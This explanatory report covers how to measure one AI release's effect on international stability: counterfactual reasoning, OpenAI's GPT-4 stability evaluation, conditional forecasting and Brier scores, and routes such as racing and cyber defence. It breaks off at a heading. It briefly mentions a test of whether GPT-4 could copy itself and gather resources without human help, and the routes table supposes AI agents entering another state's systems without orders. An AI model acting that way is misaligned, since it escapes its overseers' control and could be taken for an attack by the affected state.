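# Measuring the effect of a general-purpose AI system on international stability

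## What does it mean to measure one AI system's effect on international stability?

A general-purpose AI system is a computer program that can do many tasks its developer never specified, such as translating a letter, writing code or summarising a diplomatic cable. A powerful new system might make relations between states less stable, for instance by alarming a rival government or helping an army find its targets. It might also make them more stable by giving officials better analysis in a crisis. Measuring one system's effect means finding out whether its release made these relations more or less stable. OpenAI examined this question for GPT-4 in 2023 and published findings but no method, and no procedure has become established since. The terms needed to think about the question come from nuclear strategy, statistics and programme evaluation.

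### What counts as one system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose AI from narrow AI, such as a chess program, and a model from a system. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and a system is the product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications.

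After an AI system is released, it becomes harder to define where that system begins and ends. Developers retrain parts of the model, connect it to new databases and adjust its filters, often under the same name. Other companies access the model through a programming interface and sell it inside their own products. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot recall them. Engineers can also train a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, a process called distillation, which transfers some of the stronger model's abilities to another company's product, possibly in another country.

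What counts as one AI system depends on the purpose of the measurement. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of published evaluations, includes models that developers have trained to follow instructions but excludes those they have adapted to a particular use. That suits a survey of tests, but the release is a more useful unit for measuring effects on international stability. A release is one named model, with the products and interfaces through which people reach it, from a stated date. Developers can delay or change a release, and releases are also what foreign governments hear about and respond to.

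Under this rule, a routine update is part of the same system, but an update that adds a major ability or removes a safeguard counts as a new release with its own date. A version with looser safeguards for military customers also needs separate treatment, because a rival might ignore the consumer chatbot and react sharply to the military one. Distilled copies are not part of the system, but they count towards its effect to the extent that they would not exist without its release.

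### Strategic stability and international stability

The term "strategic stability" comes from the study of nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, defines it narrowly as a situation in which no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear first strike, and broadly as one in which nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all. This report uses the narrow definition and adds a condition on arms building. Strategic stability here means that no state gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by suddenly building up its arms (arms-race stability).

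Crisis stability depends on what a state would lose by waiting to attack. Suppose two rivals keep all their missiles in silos whose positions both sides know, and each missile carries several warheads. One missile can then destroy several silos, so the side that fires first gains an advantage, and both governments know this during a crisis. Submarines that the enemy cannot find remove this incentive to strike first, because enough of them would survive to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accordingly lists helping intelligence agencies locate warheads, missiles and submarines as one way AI could undermine deterrence.

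Missile defence is the usual example for arms-race stability. If one state builds interceptors, its rival can restore the threat of retaliation by building more missiles than the interceptors can stop, and the first state then wants more interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted such defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists that treaty among the agreements that came from an effort to remove or limit the weapons that made both sides insecure.

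Governments define stability differently. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a joint US–Soviet statement is still the only formal agreement on strategic stability, and Chinese strategists emphasise an "asymmetric" version that rests on mutual vulnerability. Governments agree even less on what stability means for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, treats a shared understanding of "AI stability" as something the major powers have yet to develop.

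International stability is broader than strategic stability. It means that war, crises and arms races among states are unlikely, and that relations between states can absorb shocks without violence. Some writers already stretch the term "strategic stability" toward this broader meaning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which proposes tamper-resistant controls on AI chips, discusses both the balance of power and national sovereignty under the heading of strategic stability.

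Strategic stability in the narrow sense, meaning that neither side has reason to launch a nuclear first strike, should be measured separately from peace more broadly, because the two can move in opposite directions. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later their armies fought for weeks around Kargil, in Kashmir. Neither side attempted a nuclear first strike, so strategic stability arguably held during the war. The superpowers never fought each other openly during the Cold War, but millions of people died in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox, since confidence that nobody will start a nuclear war can make a smaller war look safe to fight. An AI model could plausibly have a similarly mixed effect, which a single verdict of "more stable" or "less stable" would hide. For example, if it improved early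 warning, it might reduce the fear of a surprise attack but also make a limited border operation easier to plan.

### The effect as a difference between two worlds

Let Y stand for some outcome, say the number of international crises in the two years after a release. Y(1) is the value of Y in the world where the developer released the model. Y(0) is the value Y would have had over the same two years without the release. The effect of the model is the difference:

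Y(1) − Y(0)

If Y counts crises, a positive difference means the release increased the number of crises, a negative difference means it reduced the number, and zero means the number would have been the same without it.

We can observe only Y(1), the outcome with the model released. Nobody can rerun the same two years without the model, a difficulty that statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers get around it by giving a drug to a random half of their patients and using the other half to estimate what would have happened without it. There is only one international system, so it cannot be split into two groups this way. Comparing countries that have access to a model with countries that lack it helps somewhat, but a government without access may still react to what its neighbours do with the model, which would make it a poor stand-in for a world without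 the release.

The years before a release can't substitute for Y(0) either. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was a year old, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China five months earlier. War broke out in Gaza that October. Comparing the number of crises before and after March 2023 would mix any effect of the model with the effects of these events.

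Even the phrase "without the model" needs a definition. In a hypothetical case, a government starts a military AI programme one month after any developer announces a model of a certain strength. A developer announces and releases such a model in January, so the programme starts in February. A competitor would have announced an equivalent model in November.

| Meaning of "without the model" | Programme would have started in | Effect of the actual release |
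|---|---|---|
| The developer never releases or announces it | December | Ten months earlier |
| The developer announces and releases it six months later | August | Six months earlier |
| The developer announces it in January but serves only a few hundred vetted firms | February | None |

Each of the three answers is correct for its own question. A developer choosing a launch date needs to compare the actual release with a delayed one, and a regulator considering access rules needs to compare it with a restricted one. The figures also depend on the assumption that the competitor would have released its model in November anyway. If the January release made the competitor hurry, its model would have come out later without that release, and the ten-month gap would be longer.

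Research on AI misuse already uses this kind of comparison. Bengio and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the extent to which a release counterfactually raises risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that measuring how much an AI helps with biological and chemical weapons requires comparing its users with similar people who rely on conventional sources. An experimenter can recruit that second group, but to measure an effect on relations between states, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the system, including what competitors would have released and when.

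### Three levels of evaluation

Most tests of AI models measure something much more immediate than an effect on international stability. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) distinguish three levels of evaluation. Capability evaluation covers what the model can do, human interaction evaluation covers what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation covers its effects on the wider system, such as a society or an economy. They use misinformation as an example. A test can show that a model produces false statements, but whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and the setting in which they read them. Whether public trust in the media declines also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers.

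The same steps apply to a military crisis. A capability test could show that a model gives plausible advice on where an enemy hides its mobile missile launchers. An experiment with staff officers could show whether they follow the advice under time pressure. Neither would show whether the rival government dispersed its launchers or put them on alert after learning that such models were in use. International stability is a matter of systemic impact, so even good results on the other two levels can only show which effects are possible.

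Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found little evidence about systemic impact. Most of what they found concerned capabilities, and relations between states was not one of the survey's six broad areas of harm. They say systemic impact is hard to evaluate partly because the systems an evaluator has to study are complex and noisy. They add that an evaluation may miss the harm it is looking for when effects are small and the causal mechanism is poorly understood.

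The position in 2026 is only somewhat better. Bengio and colleagues call research on metrics for AI's capabilities and real-world impacts "immature and fragmented". Their chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy. Elsewhere, they discuss competition between countries as an obstacle to managing risk, because it may lead governments to trade safety for speed, but they don't estimate the size of this pressure. Computer Weekly, reporting on their findings, described data on the frequency and severity of AI harms as limited for the vast majority of risks.

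AI's effects are hard to measure even in labour markets, where the data are much richer. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Another study they cite found that, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. AI can therefore have a measurable effect on one part of the labour market without a visible effect on the whole. Labour economists still disagree about these results, even though they have records on very large numbers of workers. Research on international stability has far less data to work with, because there are fewer than 200 states and few of them go to war with each other in any given year.

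### From early signs to wars

Because wars are rare, an evaluator also has to look at other final outcomes, intermediate outcomes and early indicators. A final outcome matters in itself, such as a war, an international crisis or a nuclear alert. An intermediate outcome is a change in state behaviour that may lead to a final outcome, such as a military build-up, an export control or a broken-off dialogue. *The Manhattan Trap* describes how a state that cannot keep pace in an arms race may try to disrupt its rival's weapons development, which can start a conflict. An early indicator can be observed quickly and is closely connected to the model, such as foreign demand for rival models or a defence ministry's purchase orders.

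Early indicators arrive within weeks and are easier to connect with a particular release, but they are weak evidence about war unless there is separate evidence for each step in between. The meaning of intermediate outcomes is open to dispute. Weidinger and colleagues recall a test for harmful stereotypes that included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon", which is not a harmful stereotype. A count of "destabilising" acts can go wrong in the same way if it includes every rise in a defence budget. AI spending is especially easy to misclassify. If an evaluator counted all new AI investment as arms racing, any successful model would look destabilising by definition. Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon.

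Suppose a government restricts chip exports five months after a model's release. An evaluator could claim attribution or contribution. Attribution means that a stated part of the change would not have happened without the model. For example, there would have been no restriction, or it would have come a year later. Contribution is the weaker claim that the model helped cause the restriction, perhaps alongside a trade dispute and an intelligence report. Attribution requires an estimate of Y(0), the outcome without the model. For contribution, it may be enough to show from minutes or testimony that officials considered the model and were influenced by it. The model can have contributed even if Y(1) − Y(0) is zero, because the other causes might have produced the same restriction on the same day without it.

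*Out of the Loop Again* describes a Cold War case in which Soviet officials fed one of their computer systems only selective data, which tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness, and the system gave them biased results. The system may well have contributed to Soviet fears of an attack, but it is much harder to tell whether Soviet leaders would have been any less afraid without it, because the belief predated the system.

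## How did OpenAI assess GPT-4's effect on international stability?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the steps it took to reduce them. The *GPT-4 System Card* discusses twelve kinds of risk. One, headed "Acceleration", is that a release could set off racing, which would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI studied this risk in two exercises and described both in about half a page. Only the second exercise was about relations between states.

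### The forecasting exercise and the stability evaluation

For the first exercise, OpenAI recruited forecasters and asked them how changing the launch date, publicity or sales method might affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration. It chose them for their results in forecasting competitions, citing *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner about people who do unusually well in such competitions. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and also if it publicized GPT-4 less than it had GPT-3, its 2020 model. The card has no result for the sales method.

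OpenAI did not wait the further six months, and the card doesn't explain why. OpenAI adds that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet approach to publicity has limits when people can easily try a product's new abilities. It was presumably referring to ChatGPT, which it had released quietly in November 2022 and which became famous within weeks.

It is unclear whether the forecasts changed the launch. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work before the launch partly because it worried about acceleration (an early version of the system card gave the figure as eight months). But GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI would have needed some of that time for testing anyway.

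OpenAI describes the second exercise as "an evaluation to measure GPT-4's impact on international stability" and also used it to look for structural factors that intensify acceleration. It reports the main finding in one sentence, which says that GPT-4's international impact was most likely to come through increased demand for competitor products in other countries. It also gives four examples from a "lengthy list" of structural factors: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, know-how that scientists pass on in person, and existing export control agreements. Governments use export controls to slow a rival down, but a country that can't buy a technology has more reason to develop its own.

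The finding identifies a way GPT-4 might affect other countries, but not the size or direction of the effect. French demand for a French chatbot might make France less dependent on American firms without alarming anyone. Similar growth in Chinese demand for Chinese chatbots might persuade officials in Washington that the American lead was shrinking. The card doesn't specify which of these OpenAI had in mind, or whether it meant foreign products at all. A French company that chose Google's chatbot over ChatGPT would also add to "demand for competitor products in other countries".

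| | Forecasting exercise | Stability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How would the date, publicity and way of selling affect acceleration? | What is GPT-4's impact on international stability, and what intensifies acceleration? |
| Participants | Forecasters with strong competition records; no names or number | Not given |
| Outcome | "Concrete indicators", without a list | No definition of stability |
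| Period covered | Not given | Not given |
| Comparison | A later or quieter launch, among others | Not given |
| Result | A delay and quieter publicity would reduce acceleration; no probabilities | More foreign demand for competitor products; no figures |

OpenAI gave more detail about another evaluation in the same card. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI lists five of the tasks, describes the program that let the model run code, and warns that the testers did not retrain the model for the tasks or have the final version. These details help a reader judge how much weight to give the negative result. A reader can't tell from the card whether the stability evaluation was a month of interviews or an afternoon's discussion.

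### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates. Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker worked on this forecasting for GPT-4. Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, her team studied how artificial general intelligence would affect international security and global stability. Husan Chahal, a researcher on the team, said it belonged to OpenAI's policy research group and worked both for the company and for people outside it.

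The team's best-known publication came five months after GPT-4, from a workshop it held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), including Hickey and O'Keefe, propose crisis hotlines, incident reports and joint exercises that could keep states from misreading each other. They begin by listing ways in which models could undermine the security of states, such as accidents, unintended escalation, the spread of weapons and interference with diplomacy. The list omits demand for competitor products, the route the GPT-4 evaluation had ranked first, though this proves little because they call the list partial. The proceedings are about reducing risks and don't take the question of measurement further than the system card did.

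Shoker, who left OpenAI in June 2025, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, an essay from early 2026, that OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021 and changed this rule in 2024. The 2023 finding therefore concerns a model that armed forces were not allowed to use, and under that rule commercial demand could well have looked like the most likely route. The finding may not hold for the same model under the later rule. Shoker also doubts that outsiders can learn much about the effects of military AI, because the models, the defence agencies and the war zones are all opaque.

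OpenAI returned to the subject in February 2026 with *AI and International Security*, for which Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and experts on the economics of AI. The paper describes three routes by which AI could change relations between states: through deterrence, through the resources that national power depends on, and through governments' understanding of their rivals. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the outcome. Unlike the 2023 evaluation, the paper states its method, but it addresses an easier question because it covers AI as a whole, avoids predictions about dates and doesn't try to isolate the effect of one model.

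OpenAI had a good opportunity to repeat the exercise in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that was significantly better than its predecessor in languages other than English and cost half as much for businesses that connected it to their own software. Both changes could have drawn foreign customers away from local products, the opposite of the effect OpenAI had predicted for GPT-4. OpenAI does not appear to have made a new forecast.

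OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) mostly covers what the model can do in tests. It rates the model's risk in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, cybersecurity and the ability to act on its own. With twelve attempts at each task, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of a set of high-school hacking challenges and 2% of the professional ones. But the risk ratings would be the same however foreign governments reacted to the model.

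A later system card, such as one for GPT-6 Astra or an Anthropic Claude model, repeats the GPT-4 exercise only if it compares the planned launch with a different one and predicts what other developers or governments would do in each case.

### How a conditional forecast works

OpenAI's first exercise used conditional forecasting, in which people estimate the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. The details of its questions are not public, but a hypothetical case illustrates the method. A developer has a model ready and must choose between releasing it now and waiting six months.

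1. The developer picks an indicator that anyone can check on a fixed date. For example: "By 31 December next year, at least two foreign governments will have announced funding for a national language model."
2. It describes the two options precisely enough for everyone to imagine the same thing, including who would get access and at what price.
3. Each forecaster gives two probabilities for the indicator, one for a release now and one for a delay.
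4. The developer combines the answers, perhaps by taking the median. It gets 60% for a release now and 50% for a delay.
5. It subtracts the second figure from the first and gets a gap of ten percentage points.

With a fixed end date, governments have six months less to react to a model released after a six-month delay than to one released now, so the probability may fall simply because they have less time. The developer could instead count a fixed number of months from each launch, but then the two figures would cover different periods, with different elections and rival models. Neither choice is wrong, but a single question can't distinguish between a delay that prevents the announcement and one that postpones it.

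### Why the gap may not be an effect

The ten-point difference could appear even if an early release had no effect, because developers don't choose launch dates at random. A developer may release sooner when its rivals are active and later when they are less active, and active rivals make government funding more likely whatever the launch date.

Suppose the indicator comes true in 70% of futures with busy rivals and 30% of futures with quiet ones, whatever the launch date. The table divides 200 possible futures by what the developer does.

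| Developer's choice | Futures with busy rivals | Futures with quiet rivals | Futures in which the indicator comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now | 90 | 30 | 63 + 9 = 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Delays | 40 | 40 | 28 + 12 = 40 of 80 (50%) |

A forecaster who knew all this would correctly answer 60% and 50%, because a delay by the developer is evidence that its rivals are quiet. But a law that forced the developer to delay in all 200 futures would not change how often the indicator came true. Rivals are busy in 130 futures and quiet in 70, so the indicator would come true in 91 + 21 = 112 of them, or 56%. The figure would also be 56% if the developer released the model at once in all 200.

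Statisticians write the forecaster's second answer as P(indicator | delay), the probability of the indicator given that a delay happens. They write P(indicator | do(delay)) for the probability of the indicator if someone imposes the delay from outside. Only a difference between two probabilities of the do() type, such as P(indicator | do(delay)) and P(indicator | do(no delay)), is a causal effect.

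The forecast could also err in the opposite direction and miss a real benefit of waiting. A developer might delay because it has found something dangerous in its model. If word got out, governments might rush to fund models of their own. Futures with a delay would then contain more racing because of the discovery, not the delay.

A developer can reduce this problem by giving forecasters a reason for the delay. It could ask them to assume that a burst pipe has closed its data centre for six months, or that it chose the launch date by drawing lots. OpenAI may have done something similar. It says it asked how "tweaking" features of the launch might affect the indicators, which sounds like a request for causal judgements. If so, its forecasters probably imagined the same company in the same market with a different launch date. That would be a sounder question, but the answer would depend entirely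 on the forecasters' ideas of how rival firms behave. A real delay would be a poor test of those ideas, because it would have real reasons behind it.

### Why half of the forecast can never get a score

The usual way to mark a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For N yes-or-no questions it is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 60% gets (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

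The squares give forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true probability is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot affect the first term on the right. The second is zero only if f equals p, so the forecaster's best strategy is to state what they believe.

A conditional forecast can be scored this way only for the condition that occurs. Suppose the developer releases its model now and two governments do announce funding. Ana had forecast a 60% chance of this if the model was released now and 50% if it was delayed. Ben had said 60% either way, and Chloe had said 60% and 20%. All three get a score of 0.16, even though they disagreed about the effect of waiting, which was what the developer wanted to know.

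OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the forecasts for a September 2023 launch can't be checked against an outcome. If OpenAI published its questions, an evaluator could score the forecasts for the March launch but could never score the predicted benefit of waiting another six months.

A developer can avoid this only by giving up some control over the decision. It could commit to a lottery with a 90% chance of releasing now and a 10% chance of waiting, and multiply the forecasters' scores by ten if the lottery selects waiting. Both options would then count about equally on average, so forecasters would have a reason to think hard about each. The launch date would also no longer depend on what rivals were doing. A company with billions of dollars at stake seems unlikely to agree to this for a major model, but it might for smaller decisions, such as which of two similar countries gets a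 product first.

Scoring the same forecasters over many launches is more practical. Some developers release early and others wait, so forecasts about early release and forecasts about delay both eventually get scores. Those scores would show whether a group can predict what follows launches and what follows delays, but not whether the developers' choices caused the difference, because their reasons for launching or waiting could also affect what happened next.

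### How accurate are forecasters about AI and about war?

"Superforecasters" earned their reputation in contests where they mostly predicted political events up to about a year ahead. That record is a reason to trust them on questions with many precedents, such as whether a government will fall before the summer. The launch of GPT-4 had few precedents, and the forecasters had to predict how companies and ministries would respond to a kind of product that had been popular for less than four months.

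Forecasters of that period did badly at predicting AI progress. In one set of forecasts on standard AI tests, including one of competition mathematics, they expected much less progress by mid-2022 than took place, and the true results fell at the far upper end of the range they had thought possible. If the GPT-4 forecasters also underestimated how fast rivals would move, their estimates for an early launch and a late one were probably both too low, but the gap between them could have been too large or too small. For example, if they gave 60% and 50% for an event that was almost certain to happen whichever launch date was chosen, the true gap would have been close to zero.

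Researchers have continued to use the method. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters answered conditional questions. For example, they estimated how likely progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI equalled the best human researchers on several AI research tasks by 2027. Because only 18 people took part, the answers are best read as a sample of informed opinion. If AI has not reached that level by the end of 2027, the forecasts that assume it has cannot be scored.

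Unconditional forecasts are easier to check than conditional ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed predictions for 2025 from a survey. Roughly half the questions asked how AI would perform on tests related to AI research, and the rest covered real-world effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. The respondents tended to be early in their careers and to rate the risk of an AI catastrophe as high. Even a good score on such a survey would be weak evidence of how well anyone can predict a foreign ministry's reaction.

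Wars are even harder to study this way because they are so rare. Suppose that two rivals have a 1% chance of going to war in any given year. Someone who forecasts 0% every year for a century can expect a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Suppose that a new model then raises the risk from 1% to 1.2%. By the formula above, a forecaster who misses this and stays at 1% has an expected score only (0.010 − 0.012)² = 0.000004 worse than one who gets it right. An increase of a fifth in the risk of war would matter a great deal, but the difference in scores would be too small to detect in any record of forecasts that people could realistically collect.

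AI systems have made forecasts much cheaper, and Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now predict world events about as accurately as experts. A developer could therefore ask a model thousands of conditional questions before a launch, then score the forecasts whose conditions come true. These questions would help with indicators that change often, such as export rules or government contracts. The developer still could not observe what would have happened if it had launched on the date it rejected.

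### Did demand for competitor products grow in 2023 and 2024?

OpenAI's finding about competitor products can at least be checked, unlike the forecast about a delay, because OpenAI did release GPT-4. At first glance, the finding appears correct.

- **China:** Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4. Alibaba followed in April, and several Chinese companies opened chatbots to the general public from the end of August.
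- **France:** Three researchers founded Mistral AI in April 2023. It raised €105 million in June, before it had a product, and about €600 million a year later.
- **The Gulf:** The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, published the weights of its Falcon model in May 2023 and those of a much larger version in September. The Emirati company G42 backed Jais, a model for Arabic, that August.
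- **Britain:** Shoker and colleagues cite a report from March 2023 that the government would spend £900 million on a supercomputer, in a bid to build a "BritGPT".

The dates weaken the case that GPT-4 was the cause. The British government announced its supercomputer on 15 March, the day after the launch, and a project of that size takes more than a day to plan. Baidu had said in February that its chatbot was coming. The Abu Dhabi institute began to train Falcon in December 2022, so it must have planned the model no later than a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT is a strong candidate for the cause of much of what came later, and it counts as a separate release even though the same company made both.

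Each country also had reasons of its own. OpenAI did not offer its products in mainland China, so Chinese users who wanted a chatbot were always likely to use a Chinese one. When they could get one depended on the authorities, whose rules for such services took effect in August 2023. In May 2024, competing Chinese developers cut their prices sharply, which would have raised use regardless of what OpenAI did. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had worked on Meta's LLaMA models. Their background fits another part of OpenAI's analysis, the know-how that scientists carry with them, better than it fits a surge of demand caused by GPT-4.

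Most of these examples are also evidence of supply rather than demand, since governments and investors can fund models and companies that hardly anyone wants to buy from or use. To measure demand, an evaluator would need monthly figures for users, sales or downloads in each country. Even then, buyers did not always choose between OpenAI and a rival. For example, G42 signed a partnership with OpenAI in October 2023, two months after Jais appeared.

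Even if good figures existed, a rival chatbot's total number of users wouldn't show whether GPT-4 had enlarged its market or taken its customers. Suppose a European chatbot grew from one million users to five million in the year after GPT-4's release. If it would have reached four million without GPT-4, the release added a million users. If it would have reached six million, the release left it with a million fewer, because some people who tried GPT-4 stayed with it.

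OpenAI's finding is also a comparison, because it ranks demand for competitors' products as the most likely form of international impact. Testing that ranking would also require examining the other forms OpenAI considered, which the system card doesn't name.

Finally, the prediction was easy to get right, because almost anyone would have expected more demand for chatbots of every kind after ChatGPT's success. For example, if growth in foreign products was 95% likely given a true finding and 90% likely given a false one, someone who was 50% sure of OpenAI's finding beforehand should be about 51% sure after seeing the growth of 2023 and 2024.

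## How could a deployed model change relations between states?

A deployed model could change relations between states in at least seven ways. In its evaluation of GPT-4, OpenAI ranked one of them, foreign demand for competitor products, above the others it considered. The ways differ in who acts, how soon the effect arrives and whether it calms or alarms other governments. An evaluator has to choose among them before deciding what to measure, because a study of chatbot sales in Europe would miss a change in how two armies monitor each other.

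### Misuse, accident and structure

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink's 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, distinguishes between misuse, accidents and structural harm, following Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019). In misuse, someone deliberately uses a technology for a harmful purpose that its makers did not intend. In an accident, the intended use has a harmful effect that nobody wanted, either because the technology fails or because it works but has a bad side effect. Structural harm comes from the way AI changes the economy, politics or the balance of power, and it can happen even when nobody misuses the technology and nothing fails.

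The developer's rules can determine whether a use counts as intended or as misuse. An army that planned an attack with GPT-4 would have been misusing it under OpenAI's old ban on military use, but a similar use by an approved customer might count as intended under the later rule. A neighbouring state would have the same reason to worry in either case.

Tests of a model alone can find some forms of misuse, because a tester can ask for a forged recording or a working cyberattack and see whether the model supplies it. Such tests do not detect structural effects. Suppose an army uses a model to schedule its fuel deliveries and can now mobilise in three days instead of six. The schedules are correct, the developer permits this use, and no single answer would alarm a tester. But a neighbour that used to count on six days' warning may now keep troops at the border permanently. To predict this, an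 evaluator has to know how much warning the neighbour needs and whether it has noticed the change, neither of which can be learned by testing the model.

### Seven routes

The times in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them.

| Route | Who acts, and what the model changes | First visible sign | Time to an effect | How it could destabilise | How it could stabilise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
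| Racing and demand for rival models | Developers and governments fund or hurry their own models | Funding announcements | Months to years | Rivals cut safety work for fear of falling behind | States depend less on one supplier |
| Armed forces and intelligence services | They analyse, plan and find targets faster | Contracts | Months to years | A rival fears for its hidden weapons | Better warning and monitoring of treaties |
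| Cyber attack and defence | Attackers and software maintainers find flaws faster | Break-ins, security updates | Days to months | More intrusions and disputes over blame | Faster repair |
| Influence operations | Political groups and foreign agencies make persuasive fakes cheaply | Forged recordings or texts | Days to months | Public hostility, or a sudden change of foreign policy | Faster detection of forgeries |
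| Advice to officials | Officials ask a model what a rival intends | Purchases by ministries | Weeks to years | Many governments make the same mistake | Better analysis and clearer messages |
| Dependence on foreign access | One government can cut off another country's users | An order or a threat | Hours to weeks | Distrust among allies | Both sides have a reason to stay on good terms |
| Unauthorised acts by AI agents | An agent enters another state's systems without orders | A breach notice | Minutes for the act, months for the response | The victim takes it for an attack | Governments agree to report incidents |

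### Racing and dependence on foreign access

Developers can set off a race between states by publishing their models or by withholding them. In their SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues consider it plausible that open access could narrow the gap between states, including in military technology, while also helping malicious groups. They consider it equally possible that restrictions could lead states that feel inferior to respond with trade measures or destabilising weapons. The report gives a mild example of such a response. After the United States restricted China's access to AI chips, China's responses included a resolution at the UN General Assembly criticising multilateral export controls.

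In June 2026, the United States went beyond restricting chips and restricted access to AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Five days later, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026), G7 leaders meeting in Évian were discussing a scheme for "trusted partners". The US government had lifted the controls by 1 July, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), although Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

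The order also encouraged racing between states. European leaders responded by calling for advanced models of their own, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. Researchers disagreed about what Europe should do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin says that Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete and would secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats over trade. Rieck's proposal would make Europe less dependent but add another competitor, while Röttger's would avoid the competition but risk a trade dispute between allies.

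### Armed forces and cyber security

A model that finds missile launchers in satellite images could help a state check that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit, or help it destroy the launchers. An attack requires faster results, since an inspector can count launchers once a month but an attacker has to know where each one is at the moment of firing. An evaluator would therefore want to know how quickly an army gets results from the model, as well as how accurate they are.

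In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write that verification and AI-enabled crisis management could help keep small wars from spreading. They also expect AI-enabled monitoring to make some dangers easier to observe. Developers have some influence over military uses through their terms of service, but governments can penalize them for using it. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the US government put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

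Whether a security flaw is fixed or exploited often depends on who finds it first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), issued with the agencies of Australia's closest intelligence allies, warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Any resulting increase in intrusions can damage relations between states, because a victim often can't tell whether an intruder came to spy or to prepare sabotage.

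AI also helps defenders work faster. Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws identified by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites this figure and adds that the flaws were of familiar kinds. It also reports that in networks divided into separate zones, AI-enabled attacks often stalled until a human expert gave more guidance.

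A security update protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. A ministry that updates its software once a year may therefore be in more danger just after an update is released than before. A developer could make a model's release more stabilising by giving software maintainers access some weeks before everyone else.

### Influence and advice

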